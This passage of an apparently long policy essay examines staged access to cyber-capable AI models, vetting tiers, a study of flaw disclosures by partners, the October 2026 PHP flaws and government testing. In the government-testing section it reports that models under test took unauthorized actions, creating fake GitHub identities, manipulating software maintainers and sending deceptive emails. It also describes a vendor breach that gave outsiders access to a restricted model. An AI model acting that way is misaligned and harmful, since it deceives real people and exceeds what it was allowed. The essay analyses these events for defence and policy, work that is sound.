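Before giving staff Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for signs that the model would act against its developer's intentions. A day is enough to catch obvious problems but too short to watch a model carry out a week-long task, and OpenAI's experience suggests that some faults appear only in long tasks. Anthropic also promises to cover internal models in its periodic risk reports if it decides they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

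Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. How this works in practice is less clear, because no dated example like Anthropic's seems to be public.

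## Partners and vetted professionals: how the first outsiders are chosen

A developer can pick the first outsiders itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or publish conditions and let people apply, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity models. By October, Anthropic was taking applications too.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, so that selected organizations could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. It named 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organizations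 that build or maintain critical software also got access.

The partners' access was for defensive work. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. Anthropic expected them to share lessons with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

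Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits are for Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company much less than their face value. Recipients can use them to find many flaws and draft repairs, but they need cash to pay maintainers to check the results.

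At launch, Anthropic explained its choice of partners only in general terms, saying that their systems made up a large share of what attackers around the world could target. It gave a clearer criterion on June 2, when it added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

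Outsiders can't check the 100 million figure, because Anthropic published neither the calculation nor a list of the new partners. The criterion also accounts only for how much harm an attack would do, and not for how much the model would help prevent it. Suppose one company has 100 million users and a security team that would find 90 percent of its serious flaws without the model, while another has 20 million users and a team that would find only 10 percent. If the model finds everything the teams miss, it would protect an expected 10 million users per flaw at the first company (100 million × 0.1) and 18 million at the second (20 million × 0.9). The smaller company should therefore get the model first, provided it has people who can fix what the model finds. That condition is important because Anthropic itself considers checking and repairing flaws to be the slow part now.

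Choosing partners one at a time also doesn't scale. Anthropic had admitted about 200 partners when it wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

### OpenAI's trusted access programs

OpenAI had started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber earlier in 2026, with $10 million in credits for teams that had a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI added levels to the program with stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that people at the highest level would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI was worried about much the same risks as Anthropic, but it wanted to reach more defenders and relied on verifying each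 one.

By June, OpenAI had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it replaced the two levels for vetted users with Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most security teams, and Daybreak Red, for work such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

Red allows much more advanced work than Blue does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI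 picked these requests because they were advanced, so Blue may well help more with everyday work such as analyzing malware.

Access is also staged within the tiers. By late November, Blue users could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but needed Red approval to get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had said it was working on extending reduced refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Astra to Blue customers, but it then did so only for those whose organization also had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on November 5 in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires separate approval even for organizations that already have Red.

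OpenAI restricts a biology model in a similar way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for approved companies and institutions in the United States, with Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first customers. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, they must also name someone responsible for safety, and the person applying must pass a government ID check. In September, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide. OpenAI also offers a less restricted option, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which invites vetted organizations to use its general models for biological work.

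Individuals can join Daybreak Blue but can't apply for GPT-Rosalind. This seems reasonable because a vendor can often patch a software flaw within days, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer. A research institution also has safety staff who can notice what a colleague is doing.

### How a stage became a tier

In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted ordinary users to have models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The restriction was therefore a tier for Mythos Preview itself, but a stage for models of its class, meant to end when those safeguards were ready.

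Fable 5 met the condition for most uses in June. Anthropic has since kept releasing the two versions in parallel, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reports a score only for Mythos. The public can now use nearly all of the model's capabilities outside the restricted areas. Only vetted users can use the rest, and Anthropic hasn't set a date for lifting that restriction.

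Until October, security professionals outside Glasswing could apply for looser safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* described this as a step before access to Mythos itself. On October 6, Anthropic expanded the scheme, its Cyber Verification Program, to include Mythos and divided it into three tiers:

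- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analyzing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for organizations only and normally for up to 75 people in each.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, with up to 25 people in each.

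All three tiers include Mythos, so the name no longer implies that only a small group has access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, and the company aims to decide within two days. If approved, the researcher uses the same model as a team testing a power grid, but with safeguards of a different strength.

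Anthropic's early partners still have an advantage. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access for current models without a new application, while it and the US government review every other applicant for that tier in depth. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most such operators to Defense Access. Yet many Glasswing members were chosen because their code was important. If everyone had applied in October, some of those members would probably have ended up in a lower tier, so the order of access still matters after the first stage has ended. The effect may be small, because some members surely do qualify and the exemption doesn't cover future models.

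### Who checks, and what the developer can see

| | Project Glasswing | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organizations that Anthropic selects | Organizations; individuals for Defense Access only | Organizations; individuals normally for Blue only | Organizations only |
| Who vets | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI | OpenAI |
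| What it unlocks | Mythos Preview, for defensive work | Looser cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Fewer refusals on some general models; cyber models under Red | A specialized biology model |
| What the developer logs | Not specified in the launch announcement | Requests and responses, kept for 30 days by default with Mythos | OpenAI monitors use; approval brings no exemption from data retention | Not specified in the launch announcement |

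The lower levels require less vetting. For Defense Access, an organization verifies its identity, describes its work and attests that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence that its staff do this work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic may turn down applicants if a government could force them to hand over access, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity for others. It also warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval.

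Neither company can be sure what people will do after approval, so both need logs to detect misuse. But a security team's logs may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, which makes the logs valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store their logs in cloud systems they control while Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them. Until that is ready, some customers with an existing exemption can use the program with no data retention. This protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with less to examine if a customer's employee misuses the model.

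### Which defenders should come first

Differential access means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A 2025 framework gives developers three options. They can promote access by opening a low-risk system to everyone or paying useful defenders to adopt it. When the risk is higher, they can manage access with identity checks and tiers. When a model could give ordinary criminals the abilities of a state, they can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

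Anthropic had some reason to put Mythos Preview in the last category. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's test on flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Willison, a software developer who was not a partner, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he still thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Glasswing fits denial by default, and the program Anthropic opened in October is managed access, the approach OpenAI started with.

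The framework ranks defenders by how critical they are and how mature, meaning how well they can secure and use such a model. It identifies three types:

- Keystone defenders are both critical and mature, such as the makers of major operating systems.
- Low-maturity critical actors are just as important but lack staff or modern equipment, like many energy companies.
- Force multipliers are skilled but less critical in themselves, such as independent researchers who find flaws in other people's software.

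Developers should give priority to keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors. Force multipliers get access later and would probably be among the first to lose it if a model suddenly became much more dangerous.

A large cloud company is an easy choice for early access. Many other organizations depend on its security, its engineers can act on the findings, and one repair can protect thousands of customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all among Glasswing's first partners. But such a company would also be among the first to buy or build such tools itself, so early access mainly saves it time.

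A small water utility, say one that serves 20,000 people and has one IT employee, is much harder to help. An attack on it could be serious for the town but would affect far fewer than 100 million people, whereas a flaw in control software it shares with thousands of other utilities might affect close to that many. Under the framework, developers should therefore also consider the suppliers and security firms that protect operators, and Anthropic's June expansion included many software vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) likewise describes a partner program through which security companies build OpenAI models into their products.

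The utility could also apply directly. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators, but from December 15 it will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. A single IT employee may struggle to set this up. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants recipients to use this support within six months.

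A utility may benefit more from staff training than from early access to a new model. Many attacks on infrastructure begin with a careless setting rather than an unknown flaw. The criminals who disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline, in 2021 got in through a remote-access account that required only a password. A utility can fix a problem like that in an afternoon with a checklist, whichever model it has.

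A volunteer who maintains open-source code doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types. She looks like a force multiplier because she is a skilled individual, but if half the world's web servers run her code, she is also a critical actor, even though she has no budget. Anthropic's criterion works better than the framework's ranking in her case because it considers the harm an attack on the code would cause rather than the importance of the organization behind it.

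In April, she could request Mythos Preview through Anthropic's separate program for open-source maintainers. She can now apply as an individual for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. For Blue, she has to be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify her identity and use a physical security key. Identity checks will put off some maintainers who work under a pseudonym, but there is good reason to require them. In 2024, a contributor with an apparently false identity hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending years earning its maintainer's trust.

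She may not need help finding flaws, either. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, as saying that he spends hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. A model that finds more flaws will only add to her workload unless it also helps her check and repair them, or someone pays for her time.

### The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small unauthorized group was using Mythos Preview. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report, one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group had used the model continuously since its release, still had access, and had not used it for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dated the first access to April 7, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

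Anthropic was more cautious, saying it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the breach was confined to the vendor's systems. Anthropic and the press agree on the vendor's role, but the account of what the group did with the model, and for how long, depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

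By these accounts, the group did not get in through a Glasswing partner, so the same breach could have happened if Anthropic had admitted 5 organizations instead of 50. The risk depends on how many people can reach the model, including employees of the developer's suppliers, and that number grows quickly. Suppose 50 organizations each give 20 people access, and each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in over six months. The chance of at least one breach is then about 39 percent (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000). With 200 organizations, it is about 86 percent.

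Hosting did limit the damage. Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. But if Bloomberg was right, the group used the company's most restricted model for about two weeks without being stopped. Logs are little use if nobody is watching the part of the system the intruders are using. The apparent lack of attacks isn't very reassuring either, because a foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would have tried not to be noticed.

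Anthropic's current rules for Red Team and Specialized Access should make some breaches less likely. Organizations must attest that they use company-controlled devices, conduct background checks and have phishing-resistant sign-in methods. If an organization exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. But these rules apply to customers, and the weak point in April was one of Anthropic's own vendors.

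## The argument that defenders need a head start

The other main argument for staging concerns the world's software more than the model itself. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who maintain a program and the people who want to break into it. If both get the model on the same day, an attacker needs only one good flaw, while the maintainers have to find and repair as many as they can. Early access gives maintainers a head start, meaning time with the capability before attackers have an equal one.

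The argument has four premises:

- The restricted model is clearly better at finding flaws than anything attackers have.
- The defenders who get it can put it to use.
- Their fixes reach users before attackers catch up.
- The people and firms left out end up no worse off.

### How much time defenders need

Call the time until attackers have an equal capability the lead. Within it, defenders have to find a flaw, verify that it is real, write a fix and get users to install it. The time left over is the margin:

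margin = lead − (find + verify + fix + install)

In an invented example, the four steps take 30, 45, 30 and 60 days, so defenders need 165 days in all. A lead of 180 days leaves a margin of 15 days. A lead of 90 days leaves a margin of −75 days, which means attackers have an equal model 75 days before users finish installing the fix.

If the developer released the model to everyone at once, the lead would be zero and the margin would be −165. Withholding the model from everyone until rivals caught up would give the same result, because defenders and attackers would still start at the same time. The argument is therefore strong against both alternatives. It is weaker against a wider early release, for example to 500 defenders instead of 50, because the extra defenders would get a head start too. The objection to that plan is that it raises the risk of a leak.

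A group that gets access later also has a smaller margin. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If those models had arrived after exactly 6 months, the partners admitted on April 7 would have had 239 days to prepare, those added on June 2 would have had 183, and professionals who could apply for Mythos from October 6 would have had at most 57. If the work took each group the same invented 165 days, their margins would be 74, 18 and at most −108 days.

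The formula describes one flaw, but a team with a good model may have thousands. Suppose a team finds 1,000 flaws in 30 days and then verifies and fixes 5 a day. With a 180-day lead and 60 days for installation, fixes must be ready by day 120, so the team can fix 450 flaws in time. Finding the flaws in 15 days would raise that number to 525, while verifying and fixing 10 a day would raise it to 900. Such a team would gain much more from extra people to repair flaws than from a better model for finding them.

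### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Mythos Preview was well ahead of public models when it appeared. One test used by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ExploitBench, asks a model to write working exploits in a controlled environment and reports the share of attack goals it achieves. Mosk gives these scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
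|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Selected partners | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | The public | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | The public | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | The public, with open weights | 21.4 |

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would do against a company that was watching for attacks.

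The gap between the leading American companies was smaller than Anthropic's restrictions might suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and its score on ExploitBench was 71 percent of Mythos Preview's. On another test, with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. But an attacker using the public version of GPT-5.5 would first have to defeat its safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 is a better guide to what an ordinary criminal could use freely, and it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview.

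It is harder to say when anyone caught up, because comparable independent scores don't seem to be public for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted version, or for the general models that followed it. The AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. The real lag may have been longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Axios later described Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as nearly as good at hacking, which suggests the gap was closing but isn't a score on the same test.

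Attackers can also use the developer's own models instead of waiting for a rival's. Bloomberg reported that an unauthorized group had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. Fable 5, built on a model of the same class, reached the public 63 days after Glasswing began, and after that defenders' lead depended partly on Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found was apparently too narrow to end that lead, but a broader one could have. A spy agency, a skilled criminal group and a teenager with a downloaded model will probably reach the same capability at different times, so defenders may have a comfortable lead over one and none over another.

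### What the partners did with it

The best evidence on what defenders gained is Mosk's study, published in November 2026. It covers the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk counted the flaws published each month in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026 and compared the growth with that of 267 Chinese firms, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms throughout.

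This comparison isolates the effect of access only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They showed no clear difference in trend before March, when the launch partners already had early access. Mosk also tried a pretend launch date one year earlier and found no effect, which supports the comparison.

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent. The partners also disclosed many more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Much of the work on AI and software security has instead concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm because they crash the program.

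The partners don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. A vendor normally reserves an identification number once it has confirmed a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22.

There is reason to be careful with the headline figure. When Mosk compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, a closer match in size, disclosures rose by only about 40 percent. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing after that. The estimates from the comparison with Chinese firms were also lower in those first two months, so the short period may explain much of the gap between the 40 percent estimate and the headline figure.

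The other reason is that the partners' own security teams account for only about a third of the raw increase. Their finds rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. Outside reports roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. These people didn't have Mythos Preview, though they could have used public models. The eightfold rise in internal finds is therefore stronger evidence for the model's usefulness than the doubling of the total.

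### Whether attacks fell

The results on attacks look impressive at first. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share already being exploited at publication, known as zero-day exploitation, fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms and 60 percent relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

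However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, 13 firms published about 29 flaws each per month, or 377 in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7 percent) within three months. If the firms publish 120 percent more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8 percent even though nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk recognizes this and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

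A benefit could still appear later. Before April, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-day exploits they used that summer. The partners also see only about four such cases a month between them, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction. So far, the study is good evidence that the partners found more flaws and that attackers did not rush to exploit the additional ones, but it is not evidence that the head start stopped attacks.

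The study also can't show how a typical defender would do, because Anthropic picked the partners and most have large security teams. A hospital with the same model might produce a long list of flaws that nobody has time to read. Mosk could see only the flaws that firms disclosed, not those they kept private, and could not see when users installed the fixes.

After the June expansion, disclosures by the 26 large firms rose by about a third relative to those by Chinese and Russian firms, which might mean that latecomers were catching up. This is the closest the study comes to testing the order of access rather than access itself. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change, and Anthropic hasn't said which firms joined. If it published the names and dates, other researchers could run a much better test.

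### The people left out

Outside researchers had been finding flaws in the partners' software for years, often for bug bounties (payments for each valid report). They now had to compete with company teams that used a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the partners' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop working.

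This is encouraging for the firms outside the program, since some skilled people turned to their software. But the change per person is small. The 981 researchers who had worked mainly on the partners' code each found about one fewer flaw there every two years, and some of that drop may have begun before April. Researchers who find as many flaws as before may also earn less if those firms pay smaller bounties, which the study doesn't measure.

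A firm without access might also suffer if its competitors' software becomes harder to attack, because criminals may then prefer the easier target. There is little sign that this had happened by the autumn. Attackers were still exploiting about as many flaws in the partners' products as before, so they had no obvious reason to switch targets. The problem could become more serious if the head start eventually works as intended.

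Chinese and Russian firms fell behind the partners in finding flaws, and no later stage would admit them. They still benefited from the program because they use Linux and other open-source software that the partners could repair. Whether a firm was worse off depends on whether it is compared with its own past or with its competitors. A Chinese phone maker's own code was no less secure in May than in March, but its American competitor's code had probably improved.

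### The queue for repairs

Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed for the flaws that became public. The partners took no longer than before to ship fixes for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The four Linux distributions Mosk checked still took a median of one day to pass on a fix for the partners' flaws.

These figures leave out flaws not yet fixed or disclosed, and there may be a great many. Anthropic says about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of Glasswing. If each partner had published 36 extra flaws a month, the rate for the 13 firms in the study, publishing them all would have taken more than five months. Most of the other partners are presumably smaller, so it may take longer.

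Anthropic has begun shifting its support toward repairs, and many partners now use the model to write patches. It can write them quickly, but somebody still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes, for example, how the security team for PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, has a member read every report and try to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Better models could reduce the number of bad reports, but many more people can send them as models get cheaper.

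The simple formula leaves out that publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If attackers need 5 days to turn a fix into an exploit and a customer takes 60 days to install the fix, that customer is exposed for 55 days, even if attackers don't get a model as capable as the defenders' for years.

If attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves, the customer is still better off. Mosk cites research in which customers waited an average of 34 days after a zero-day attack was detected before they could begin installing a patch. But if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, publishing the fix made a slow customer less safe for those 55 days. Nobody knows how many of the flaws found with Mythos Preview are of this kind. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures,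 so attackers had more of it available to use.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP shows how long the four steps can take even when everyone involved treats the flaw as urgent. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious of two related flaws back to 2024, when a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to attack this, and every possible repair had drawbacks. One would have broken existing software, another would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to many add-ons written by other people. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose, so the repair stalled for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure."

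The team had a head start of about two years and didn't use it, partly because it didn't know how dangerous the flaw was. AI-assisted research showed how dangerous it was. The foundation arranged a scan of PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits the decisive reports to others. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30 as part of an OpenAI program for open-source software, and on August 11 it reported a way to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. If two friendly teams could find the problem at the same time, a hostile team might have found it soon after.

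From then on, the repair was the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends, but it still took 71 days. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) gives two reasons from an interview with Dusch, who helped coordinate the response. The same mistake could occur in many parts of the code, and missing one instance would have meant another release. PHP's developers also publish only source code, so the fix has to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others who package it for users.

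The team therefore staged access to the fix. Packagers got it early and promised to keep it secret until a shared release date, an arrangement called an embargo. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

The fix was due for release on October 22, but at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score and no technical details. As Constantin (2026) recounts in *A structural failure*, the foundation moved the release forward by a day. It didn't release the fix at once because packagers were still preparing it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Around 20:00 UTC, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread before it deleted the video.

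Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software packages, then published patched versions more than six hours before the coordinated release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disagreed, writing that the reports did not hold up. Lorenc may have been right about the danger even if his evidence was poor, because Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17. But as Dusch pointed out, people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster. Chainguard's customers were protected a few hours early, while everyone else had to wait for the coordinated release with the patch already public.

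Amazon's finding also means that at least one attacker knew about the flaws four days before most users could install a fix. The attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently. For that attacker, the margin was negative before installation began.

Installation was slow because operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the release.

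The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not follow. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) gives much of the credit to the early work with large web hosts and says the embargo largely held despite the leaks. He also thinks everyone was lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible. If coordination made the difference, it should help next time too, but the same leaks could have led to disaster if the flaws had been easier to exploit.

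Millions of sites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the October patch had not fully fixed. Even operators who had updated within an hour in October had to update again.

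## Governments as testers, early users and gatekeepers

A government can test a model before release, use it early for its own work, or decide who else may have it. Each role needs something different, though news reports tend to call all three "government access." A testing institute needs the model and skilled staff, but not the power to stop a release. An agency that uses the model to search its own networks for flaws needs it for months, whatever the tests found. A gatekeeper needs legal power or influence over the developer, and may never run the model. In the summer of 2026, the US government took on all three roles with the same few models.

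### Testing before release

The United States and Britain each have an institute that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the American institute's first agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can stop a release.

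In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part through a task force whose members include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

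Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, much like the helpful-only versions that their own researchers use. Testing these versions shows how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail, so testers also need the version that the public will use.

These tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, Britain's institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important safeguards against hacking. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the actions to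 a few connected behaviors and began building tighter network controls. It disclosed all this itself, but a tester always has some reason to keep such incidents quiet, because developers may hesitate to lend an unrestricted model to a body that has lost control of one.

Testers also depend on developers' goodwill. A company that dislikes one report can be slower to hand over its next model. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls and can order a model off the market. Developers may therefore become more careful about which weaknesses they volunteer to CAISI.

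### Early use

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for the government to use new models as well as assess them. Section 2 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

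This is probably the best reason for a government to have a say in who gets access first. A small utility ranks low if a developer ranks partners by how many people they serve, and it is unlikely to be a profitable customer, but a government still has reason to care about it. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. Since repairs are now slower than discovery, the clearinghouse could help more than giving a model to another 50 organizations.

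The NSA's role is more awkward because it both protects government systems and gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws. If it got a new model a month before anyone else outside the developer, it might find a flaw in a router sold worldwide. It could then report the flaw, which would protect the router's owners, or keep it secret and use it to get into foreign networks. The United States already has a procedure for making such choices, but a better model would make them more frequent. While the government is the only outside user, few others are in a position to find the same flaw and report it.

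The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during this period, but leaves the details to a separate framework. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't say what the early access is for, or whether the government has to give it up afterward. The purpose matters because testers no longer need early access once they have their results, but an intelligence agency benefits from every extra week in which its targets can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

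### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order sets up the process for new models. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are above it. These are covered frontier models. Under a voluntary framework, developers can then:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
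- give the government access to a covered model for as long as 30 days before the date on which they intend to admit "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

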